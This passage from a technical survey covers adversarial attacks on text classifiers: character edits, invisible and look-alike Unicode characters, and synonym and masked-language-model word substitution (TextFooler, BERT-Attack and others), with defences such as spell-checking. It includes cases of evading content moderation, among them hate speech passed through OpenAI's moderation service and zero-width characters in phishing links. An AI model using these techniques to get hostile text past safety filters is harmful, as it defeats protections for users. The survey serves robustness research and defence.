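A word-level model maps "herat", "hert" and "hezart" to the same "unknown" vector. When Gao and colleagues gave each kind of edit the same budget on AG's News, the results were close, except that swaps did worse because each one used twice as much of the budget. Varying the dictionary between 5,000 and 20,000 words also made little difference.

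The unknown vector itself carries information about the class, though. In the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, 70% of unknown words occur in spam, so misspelling a word makes a message look more like spam. This helps an attacker who wants ordinary email blocked, but it hinders a spammer, who is the more likely attacker.

Sub-word models such as BERT can assemble almost any misspelling from fragments. For instance, "beuatiful" might become "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that this makes models more vulnerable to attack, even though some of the word is still there. They attribute this to the attacker having more inputs to choose from. By a rough count, a single swap, deletion or insertion inside "beautiful" can produce over 200 different strings. A word-level model turns nearly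 all of them into the same input, while a sub-word or character-level model can treat each one differently.

Their results on short movie reviews fit this explanation. Each figure below is the model's accuracy when the attacker may make one edit of the given kind anywhere in the review.

| Model | No attack | Swap | Deletion | Neighbouring key | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-level LSTM | 79.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
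| BERT (sub-word) | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 46.2% |
| Character-level LSTM | 70.3% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.8% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest kind of edit is about four points for the word-level model, 18 for BERT and 20 for the character-level model. Insertions do the most damage and also offer by far the most options. For example, "beautiful" has six possible internal swaps but about 200 internal insertions.

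Part of the 2018 explanation therefore still holds for sub-word models. A misspelling replaces a unit that was common in training with a sequence that was rare or absent, and a person can still read the word. However, the "unknown" vector mostly no longer explains the effect, and the finding that the kind of edit hardly matters mostly no longer holds. Against BERT, trying many misspellings of the same word makes the attack more effective, but DeepWordBug as published never does this.

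Character-level models have no dictionary of words. DeepWordBug attacks them by ranking individual characters and replacing the most important ones. In one of the paper's examples, it replaces letters in a news story with spaces, turning "could" into "co ld" and "reform" into "ref rm", and the predicted topic changes from world news to science and technology.

### DeepWordBug's results

With 30 edits per text and the best ranking score for each model, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy relative to its original value by an average of 68% for the word-level LSTM and 49% for the character-level convolutional network. The table gives the results for five of the eight datasets. The third column shows the edit budget divided by the average text length, since each substitution in the LSTM experiments misspells a different word.

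| Dataset | Words per text | Share of words misspelled | LSTM accuracy | Character network accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG's News | 41 | 74% | 90.5% → 21.3% | 90.0% → 30.8% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 54 | 55% | 98.7% → 28.5% | 98.4% → 74.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 83 | 36% | 95.5% → 42.6% | 95.2% → 46.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 130 | 23% | 95.9% → 34.5% | 95.3% → 42.8% |
| Enron email | 190 | 16% | 96.4% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 76.4% |

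The largest drop in accuracy, on AG's News, is weak evidence of fragility. Thirty edits to a text of about 40 words leave the classifier too little intact text to do much better than guess. The Enron result is stronger evidence, because the LSTM lost nearly as much of its accuracy there with only about a sixth of the words misspelled.

Some of the altered emails are hard to read. In one example, "the east texas gas system to the carthage curve" becomes "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". Gao and colleagues believe that most readers would understand their altered texts, but they report no test with readers.

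An attack that uses its whole budget produces confident mistakes. On Enron, 90% of the altered emails got the wrong label with a probability above 0.9, so a developer couldn't stop them by refusing to classify uncertain messages. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes usually leaves the classifier much less confident.

### Later attacks with fewer edits

Later attacks make fewer edits and use queries to choose them. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combined typos with synonyms. Pruthi and colleagues allowed only one or two typos per sentence. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used edits that a reader can't see.

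| Attack | Allowed edits | Limits | How it chooses an edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | Swap, substitute, delete or insert a letter | Edit distance of 30 in the main results | At random |
| TextBugger | Insert a space, delete or swap letters, use a look-alike or neighbouring key, or replace the word with a near neighbour | Sentence-encoder similarity above 0.8 | Tries one edit of each kind and keeps the most damaging |
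| Pruthi and colleagues | Swap, delete or insert a letter, or use a neighbouring key | One or two edits, never to the first or last letter, a stop word or a word under four letters | Tries every allowed edit |
| Bad Characters | Invisible characters, look-alikes, reordering and deletion codes | Up to five injections | Evolves a population of candidates |

The attack by Pruthi and colleagues is unusual because its search for a single typo is exhaustive, so if it fails, no allowed typo would have worked. With all four kinds of edit available, it lowered BERT's accuracy on the movie reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is BERT's exact accuracy on those reviews against the worst single typo. For two typos, the attack keeps the most damaging first edit and then tries every edit to the remaining words. This lowered BERT's accuracy to 24.6%, and a full search of all pairs might have lowered it further.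 The word-level LSTM was 11 points less accurate than BERT before the attack, but after one typo its accuracy was 58.6%, 13 points higher than BERT's.

The restrictions are meant to keep the text readable. In a small check with human readers, 48 of 50 reviews that had fooled the model kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. The restrictions can't prevent every change of meaning, since "loved" and "lived" differ by one neighbouring key, but one typo is unlikely to change the meaning of a whole review, and each review gets only one.

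TextBugger works on longer texts. It first submits each sentence to the classifier separately and skips those that get a different label from the whole document. It then takes the remaining sentences in order of the classifier's confidence, ranks the words in each by the effect of deleting them, and tries its five edits on one word at a time. It stops when the label changes, and gives up if the similarity to the original drops to 0.8.

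Li and colleagues tested TextBugger against commercial services, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. On IMDB reviews, it had a higher success rate than DeepWordBug against all ten targets. Against Microsoft's service, TextBugger succeeded 100% of the time and changed 5.7% of the words, while DeepWordBug succeeded 56.3% of the time and changed 10%. The comparison mostly shows the value of querying the target to choose edits, because their version of DeepWordBug picked each typo at random, while TextBugger picked the best of five edits. One of those five was a word substitution, which DeepWordBug doesn't have.

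They also showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to crowd workers, who gave the right label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The workers spotted about 30% of the errors TextBugger added and 38% of those already there. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and replaced words the hardest.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

Boucher and colleagues exploit the difference between the characters stored in a file and what appears on the screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes several characters that take up no space on the screen. It also assigns different numbers to letters that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Some control characters delete a neighbouring character from the display, and others reverse the order in which text appears so that a writer can quote English in an Arabic sentence.

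A classifier processes the stored characters. An invisible character in the middle of a word can split the word into shorter pieces, and a Cyrillic letter can make the word unknown. The 2018 explanation does apply to sub-word models in this case, because their vocabulary may contain no fragment with that character. The model receives letters in their stored order even when reordering codes change how they are displayed, and it receives the characters that deletion codes hide from the reader.

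In one example, a classifier gives "You are a coward and a fool" a 96.8% probability of being toxic. After the attack, the sentence looks the same on screen, but the probability falls to 8.2%. Boucher and colleagues found that across translation, toxicity detection, sentiment and other tasks, one injection could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and three could make most models useless. Their attacker could make unlimited queries.

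These edits come closer than typos to the invisible changes that image researchers aim for. They are a weaker test of how well a model handles language, because they exploit a weakness in how the system prepares its input. They are also a practical threat. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tested a similar attack with 24 zero-width characters, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put such characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

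### Spelling correction as a defence

A common objection to character-level attacks is that a spell-checker would undo them. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting an off-the-shelf autocorrector in front of an LSTM trained on AG's News. Without the autocorrector, the attacks reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 88.5% to between 12% and 15%. With it, accuracy recovered to 82.1% for insertions, 77.3% for swaps, 74.9% for substitutions and 62.4% for deletions. But when the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word instead of one, accuracy was only 33.7% even with autocorrection. Deleting two letters also makes the words harder for people to read, though they didn't measure by how much.

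Li and colleagues used a context-aware spell-checker from Microsoft. The table gives success rates before and after correction, on IMDB reviews for the first four services and on toxic comments for Perspective.

| Service | TextBugger | After correction | DeepWordBug | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 15.9% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
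| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 32.2% | 56.3% | 15.9% |
| Amazon | 100% | 20.8% | 68.1% | 9.8% |
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |

Spelling correction stopped most of the attacks. Some of TextBugger's remaining success comes from its word replacements, since the spell-checker corrected fewer than 10% of them.

Both tests probably overstate how well the spell-checker defends against the attack, because it corrected texts that the attack had produced against an unprotected classifier. An attacker who can query the spell-checker and classifier together can discard typos that get corrected and keep looking for one that the spell-checker misses.

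Pruthi and colleagues attacked the classifier and their defence together. The defence is a small neural network that takes a possibly misspelled sentence, predicts the intended words and passes them to the classifier. The code for the defence, *adversarial misspellings* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), includes an example in which the network turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so swapping two internal letters does not change its input.

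The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it doesn't recognise a word, the developer can have it pass the word through unchanged, use a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". The table compares these options with other defences for BERT on the movie reviews.

| Defence | No attack | One typo | Two typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
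| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Open-source spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, passing unknown words through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition with a second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second network gives the most accurate corrections, with 6.9% of words wrong compared with 10.6% for the neutral word, yet the neutral word protects BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. If $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ are the misspelled versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ is the word recogniser and $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input, then

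$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct values among } V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right]$$

A lower value means the attacker has fewer different inputs to try. For models like BERT, the value is 30.3% when the defence passes unknown words through, 14.7% when it uses the second network and 11.3% when it uses the neutral word. With the neutral word, most typos give BERT the same input, which was the one advantage of the older word-level models.

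Replacing unfamiliar words with a neutral word reduced BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89.0% to 84.0% in a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it overwrote correctly spelled names. The network had trained on the same four kinds of typo that the attack used, so the results may be worse for other kinds.

Unicode edits need a different filter. Boucher and colleagues suggest discarding invisible characters, mapping look-alikes to a standard letter, or turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition. A service that handles Arabic or Hebrew can't simply drop the codes that control reading direction, but most of these steps are easy to apply for an English-only classifier. A robustness test on unfiltered input may therefore measure the effect of a missing cleaning step more than the robustness of the classifier.

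### Tests on newer systems

Character attacks still work on some commercial classifiers. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*) used hate speech written by language models to attack omni-moderation, OpenAI's service for detecting harmful content. DeepWordBug was the least effective attack they tried, but it got 71.1% of the texts past the service. Those 120 texts came from an earlier study, which had selected some that were already close to the threshold. On a new sample of 120 texts drawn by Becker and colleagues, DeepWordBug succeeded 66.7% of the time.

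Not all of those successes were genuine. Becker and colleagues read a sample of ten altered texts and judged eight to be as hateful as the originals. If that share held for all the successes, the rate of genuine evasion would be a little over half. Both samples are small. With 120 texts, chance alone could move the success rate by about eight points either way. They tested a September 2024 version of the service, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers built on the language models of late 2026.

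The propaganda detector in the BeamAttack experiments was much more robust to DeepWordBug, but it performed a different task, so its training on adversarial examples may not explain the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much character-level attacks matter. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call word-level attacks the most prevalent threat to working systems and test their detector only against those. *Robustness in Both Domains* concentrates on character edits, on the grounds that word substitutions too often change the meaning.

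Most of the evidence also comes from English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that the standard attacks assume an alphabet and that researchers have barely studied how they apply to languages with several writing systems. Swapping two letters imitates a typo on an English keyboard, but Japanese writers usually type a word's sound and pick the characters from a menu, so a realistic error is often a wrong character with the same pronunciation. TextAttack's recipe for Chinese includes substitutions of this kind.

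## Synonym substitution from fixed word lists

Attacks that replace words with correctly spelled synonyms get past a spell-checker, the simplest defence against typos. The best known of these attacks, TextFooler by Jin and colleagues, takes its substitutes from a fixed list, in which a word has the same candidates in every sentence.

### Where the list comes from

TextFooler finds synonyms by looking for words with similar vectors. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, as antonyms do. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, set out to correct this for dialogue systems,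 where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" would send a customer to the wrong restaurant.

Counter-fitting adjusts vectors after training. It uses a set $S$ of synonym pairs and a set $A$ of antonym pairs, and measures the distance $d$ between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity. It then moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties:

$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max(0,\,1-d(\mathbf{v}'_u,\mathbf{v}'_w)) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(\mathbf{v}'_u,\mathbf{v}'_w) \;+\; \sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max(0,\,d(\mathbf{v}'_i,\mathbf{v}'_j)-d(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j))$$

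Here $\mathbf{v}$ is a word's old vector and $\mathbf{v}'$ is its new one. The antonym penalty applies until the new vectors of two antonyms are at least at right angles, and the synonym penalty applies until those of two synonyms point the same way. The last penalty applies when a word's vector moves away from those of its original neighbours $N(i)$, so it preserves information from the original training.

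Mrkšić and colleagues counter-fitted word vectors using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and the Paraphrase Database. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity, counter-fitting raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of vectors. Individual annotators average 0.78.

The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in the adjusted GloVe vectors are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The adjustment removed the antonyms, but "afford" is a verb. The five nearest neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC", which are not synonyms. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours per word, so it needs filters to remove unsuitable candidates.

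### How TextFooler chooses a substitute

The attack takes the words in order of importance, skipping stop words, and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those for which sentence-encoder similarity falls below a minimum. The encoder is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.
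4. It queries the target classifier with each text that is left. If any of them change the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, provided one lowers it at all, and moves to the next word.

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a movie review that reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These substitutions changed the label an LSTM gave the review, although a reader would still call it negative.

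The rule in step 4 favours closeness of meaning only for the final edit. For each earlier edit, such as the first eight in a text that needs nine, the attack picks the surviving candidate that most weakens the classifier's original prediction. It never goes back to check whether a word closer in meaning would have been enough.

Step 3 is also ambiguous. The paper's prose describes comparing the edited text with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the text before the latest edit. If the check follows the pseudocode, every edit can pass even when the cumulative changes leave the text far from the original.

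Jin and colleagues tested the sentence-encoder check by removing it from TextFooler. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. The part-of-speech filter evidently failed to exclude the noun. On movie reviews, removing the check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average similarity of the altered texts to the originals from 0.65 to 0.58. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy under attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2%. The check rules out some bad substitutes, and on IMDB it weakens the attack only slightly.

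### What it did to classifiers

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of five datasets. For each dataset, they trained a word-level convolutional network, a word-level LSTM and BERT as target classifiers. The last three columns of the table are for BERT.

| Dataset | Words per text | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
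| Movie reviews | 20 | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

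BERT did better than the older networks on every dataset, but only by a few points on some. The fake-news classifiers resisted the attack best because it worked mostly in one direction. Jin and colleagues found it easy to get a real article labelled fake but much harder to get a fake one labelled real, which is the error that lets disinformation past a filter.

The IMDB result is the most striking, since the attack changed only about one word in 16. The AG's News result warrants more caution because the attack changed nine or ten words in a typical 43-word news item, and the average similarity to the original was 0.57, the lowest of the five.

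That similarity score may also be a poor measure of meaning. Across the five datasets and three classifiers, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But it also suggests that the averages depend mostly on how many words the attack replaced, and much less on how good the replacements were.

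### The authors' check with human readers

Jin and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the altered texts. They used 100 movie reviews altered to attack the LSTM and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI altered to attack BERT. (As in MNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other.) Two native English speakers did each task.

| Measure | Movie reviews | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
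| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Grammar of originals, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges called each pair similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, which counted as 1, 0.5 and 0.

On these figures, most of TextFooler's successes against movie-review classifiers are genuine. The 92% comes from a small sample, though, so chance could move it by about five points either way. It also comes from attacks on the LSTM, which needed slightly fewer edits than attacks on BERT. Nobody in this study read the altered AG's News items, where TextFooler changed the largest share of words. Later studies with human readers were less favourable.

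### PWWS and the genetic attack

Two other attacks from the same period follow a similar scheme with different parts.

| | TextFooler | PWWS | Genetic attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of substitutes | Up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | WordNet synonyms, plus names of the same type | Up to 8 neighbours in counter-fitted vectors |
| Filters | Part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | No similarity check | A language model keeps the 4 that fit best |
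| Order of edits | Words ranked by deletion | Saliency combined with the best substitute's effect | Random words, within an evolving population |

PWWS uses WordNet, a database in which people have grouped words by meaning, so it doesn't need a similarity cut-off to decide what counts as a synonym. For a name, it also considers the most common name of the same type that never occurs in training texts with the correct label. This can mislead a classifier, but the new name isn't a synonym. In one viewer's negative review, the single edit that fooled the network put a 7 into the score "1/10". TextAttack's version of PWWS swaps only WordNet synonyms, so it is a somewhat different attack.

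Even a real synonym can shift the tone. PWWS turned a positive review negative, in an LSTM's judgement, by changing "funny" to "laughable".

Ren and colleagues report that PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5%, but on AG's News only from 90.6% to 56.7%. TextFooler reduced a similar network's accuracy on AG's News to 1.5%. The two networks were trained separately, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too large to ignore. WordNet probably has few synonyms for the nouns that mark a story as sport or business, while TextFooler's word vectors offer more candidates.

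The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) is older than either. It starts from 60 edited copies of a text and combines and re-edits them for up to 20 generations, changing no more than 20% of a review's words. For each edit, a language model scores how well the candidate words fit the surrounding text, and the attack picks the most damaging of the four that fit best. It succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, changing 14.7% of words. The same substitution step without the population succeeded on 52%. Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

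Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler beat the genetic attack on IMDB, succeeding 99.7% of the time while changing only 5.1% of words. However, their figures for the genetic attack are identical to those in its original paper, so they probably copied them instead of rerunning the attack. In that paper, Alzantot and colleagues trained a different LSTM and cut the reviews to 100 words. TextFooler changed about 11 words per review and the genetic attack at most about 15, so the percentages exaggerate the difference.

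### What a fixed list gets wrong

Many words have several meanings, but each word has only one position in these vectors, so its neighbours can relate to any of its meanings. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem with "The restaurant service was poor". A list might offer "broke" for "poor", which can describe a person without money but not bad service. The part-of-speech filter wouldn't help, because both words are adjectives. Only the sentence encoder's score depends on the other words in the sentence, and changing one word may not change that score enough to reject the substitution.

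This example is hypothetical, but TextFooler's real output can be worse. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran it on the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises", and it produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which changed a BERT classifier's label from positive to negative. TextFooler replaced four of the seven words, and only "flick" fits. "Citations" may have come from "offers" in the sense of price quotes. The new sentence has no clear correct label, so it is hard to count this as the classifier's mistake.

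Jin and colleagues describe similar failures in their results. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and changed "biking" to "motorcycle" because "biking" can be a noun. They also point out that the same edit can preserve the correct label in one task and change it in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely affects the sentiment of a review. In an entailment task, however, "a girl is running" doesn't follow from a premise that mentions only a kid, so if the edit changes the classifier's answer, the new answer is correct.

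Language-model substitutions can repair some of this, at the cost of suggesting "bad" for "good". Counter-fitting is designed to prevent exactly that mistake. A fixed list also makes it possible to state precisely what a robust classifier must withstand. If $L_i$ is the list for the $i$-th word $w_i$ of a text $x$, the attacker's possible texts are those that take one word from each bracket in

$$(L_1\cup\{w_1\})\times(L_2\cup\{w_2\})\times\dots\times(L_N\cup\{w_N\})$$

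and a classifier is robust on $x$ if it gives every one of them the correct label. Some defences can prove this for particular texts. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, note the drawback: most such proofs assume that the defender knows the attacker's list, and a real attacker can use any words at all.

### Why TextFooler became the standard comparison

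When TextFooler appeared, almost nobody had attacked BERT on text classification. It worked on reviews, news and sentence pairs with the same settings, and it needed roughly five to eight queries per word, few enough to run on long documents. Its code and trained classifiers were available, so researchers could easily test a new attack or defence against it.

After that, researchers kept using TextFooler because it let them compare their results with earlier work. Bouri and Saoud tested their defence for BERT on 500 IMDB reviews, using TextFooler's default parameters to allow comparison with an earlier defence. Their table ranks 12 defences, including their own, by accuracy under TextFooler alone. The attack reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%, but with their defence the accuracy under attack was 90.6%. A researcher who chose a newer attack would have to rerun all the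 older defences to produce such a table.

The choice of attacks also depends on the available software. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, used TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, partly because the TextAttack library offered few attacks newer than 2021. With the library's default settings, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, from 92.1% to 6.3%, while PWWS reduced it to 13.8% and TextBugger to 30.4%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a much newer language model, on the same task. TextFooler reduced its accuracy from 93.5% to 5.7%, so the attack was about as effective against the newer model.

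*ZeroGAR*, a late 2026 benchmark for models that classify items in a network from their text and links, still uses TextFooler as its main word-level attack, with BAE, PWWS and HotFlip as additional baselines.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, included TextFooler among the attacks they ran on Jev, a model that chooses between options supplied with each request. At least one of their text attacks changed a correct decision on 69.7% of the samples. The rate fell to 36.6% when they counted a success only if two other language models both still gave the original answer to the altered task. These figures combine TextFooler with character-level, sentence-level and other edits, so they don't show how many of TextFooler's successes would pass the check.

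## Word substitution with a masked language model

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE get substitute words from a masked language model such as BERT. The model uses the whole sentence to predict each substitute, unlike a fixed synonym list, so the substitutes usually fit the grammar and the subject. These attacks can also replace words that a list doesn't cover. Li and colleagues, who developed CLARE, give the example of "cybersecurity" in a news story, which TextFooler couldn't replace because the word isn't in its vocabulary.

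However, a word can suit a sentence perfectly and still reverse its meaning.

### The antonym problem

The classifier gave the invented restaurant review "The food was really good" a 0.96 probability of being positive, and the ranking put "good" first. Suppose BERT proposes three substitutes for "good".

| Edited text | P(positive) | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The food was really decent | 0.62 | Positive |
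| The food was really fine | 0.55 | Positive |
| The food was really bad | 0.04 | Negative |

"Bad" lowers the probability most and flips the label. But the new review is negative, so the new label is correct. An attack with no filter would stop here and record a success after changing one word. Leaving out the filter can therefore improve an attack's success rate, perturbation rate and query count, even though some of the extra successes are false.

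BERT's candidates include "bad" because opposites often fit the same blank. If a filter removes "bad", the attack keeps "fine", which lowers the probability of positive more than "decent" does, and moves on to "really". Replacing "really" with "somewhat" gives "The food was somewhat fine", which has a 0.44 probability of positive, so the label flips. If "somewhat" was the first substitute tried, the attack has used nine queries: six for the ranking, two for "decent" and "fine", and one for "somewhat". Most readers would probably still call the sentence mildly positive, though it is much less enthusiastic than the original.

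BERT-Attack and BAE both filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks, using the synonym resources that Mrkšić and colleagues built for counter-fitting. The filter only catches pairs of words that those resources treat as opposites, so a substitution that produced "The food was really cold" would probably pass. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which BAE changed "the only reason to watch this silly film" to "the only reason to watch this wonderful film". "Silly" and "wonderful" aren't exact opposites, but the edit replaces an insult with praise.

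The filter applies only to sentiment tasks. This matters for entailment tasks such as MNLI, where replacing a word with its opposite can turn a sentence that follows from the premise into one that contradicts it. Replacing a number can also change a sentence's meaning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which BERT-Attack changed "sleipnir has eight legs", a correct description of the mythical horse, to "sleipnir has six legs", which is fluent but false.

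### How BERT-Attack finds substitutes

BERT-Attack works as follows:

1. It ranks the words and keeps those at the top of the list.
2. It runs the original text through BERT once, with no words hidden. BERT returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at every position, and the attack keeps the $K$ most probable entries at each.
3. It takes the ranked words in order and removes stop words, and antonyms in sentiment tasks, from each word's candidates.
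4. It tries the remaining candidates on the target classifier by greedy search with ranking, and stops when the label changes.

Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why they don't mask the word being replaced. If the attack masked "cat", BERT would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". With "cat" visible, the predictions should stay closer to its meaning.

Rare words need an extra step, because BERT splits them into several sub-word tokens and makes a separate prediction for each. A word of $t$ tokens has $K^t$ possible combinations, so with $K = 50$, a two-token word has 2,500 and a three-token word has 125,000. BERT-Attack joins each combination into a word, uses BERT to measure how plausible it is, and keeps the best $K$. This requires no queries to the target classifier, but it takes computing time.

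Li and colleagues tested this step by running the attack without replacing split words. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp, and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI when the attack changed the premises. The attack also had to change slightly more words. On IMDB, handling split words increased the average running time from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds per review. This small increase suggests that the attack rarely scores anywhere near 125,000 combinations.

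Increasing $K$ gave the attack more candidates to try and raised its success rate. The average sentence-encoder similarity fell by less than 2%, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that all the candidates were reasonable. This is weak evidence, because an encoder may also score "good" and "bad" as similar. Li and colleagues also tried dropping candidates to which BERT gave a low probability, instead of always keeping $K$. On IMDB this reduced the number of queries only from 454 to 440, and accuracy under attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%.

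### BERT-Attack compared with TextFooler

Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers and compared the results with TextFooler's. In the last two columns, the figure for BERT-Attack comes first.

| Dataset | No attack | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 15.5% | 19.3% | 1.1%, 11.7% | 1,558, 4,403 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 4.1%, 12.8% | 273, 743 |
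| IMDB reviews | 90.9% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 4.4%, 6.1% | 454, 1,134 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 15.4%, 22.0% | 213, 357 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only a few points further than TextFooler did. Its success rate was 87.5% on IMDB, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler, and 88.7% on AG's News, compared with 86.7%. The difference in the number of edits was larger. In an average fake-news article of 885 words, BERT-Attack changed about ten words and TextFooler changed about 104.

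It also needed far fewer queries. Both attacks spend about one query per word on ranking, or 215 for an average IMDB review. That leaves roughly 240 queries for testing BERT-Attack's substitutes and 920 for testing TextFooler's. BERT-Attack was faster too, at 16.0 seconds per IMDB review compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582, or 43 minutes, for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Most of the saving over TextFooler probably comes from making fewer queries and from not running a sentence encoder on every candidate. (Li and colleagues do mention a minimum similarity, but they apparently applied it to the finished texts.)

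TextFooler did better on the SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words and are the shorter sentence in each pair. It reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. On the premises, which average 18 words, BERT-Attack did better, reducing accuracy to 16.1%, compared with 20.8% for TextFooler. Li and colleagues expected their method to struggle with very short texts, which give BERT little context, and they suggest combining it with a synonym list.

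BERT-Attack isn't clearly stronger than TextFooler against older networks. It reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 10.2%, while Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced an LSTM with the same starting accuracy to 0.3%. But BERT-Attack changed only 2.7% of the words, compared with 5.1% for TextFooler. Against a larger version of BERT, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy on IMDB from 98.2% to 12.4%, so the larger classifier was not much more robust.

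### How BAE differs

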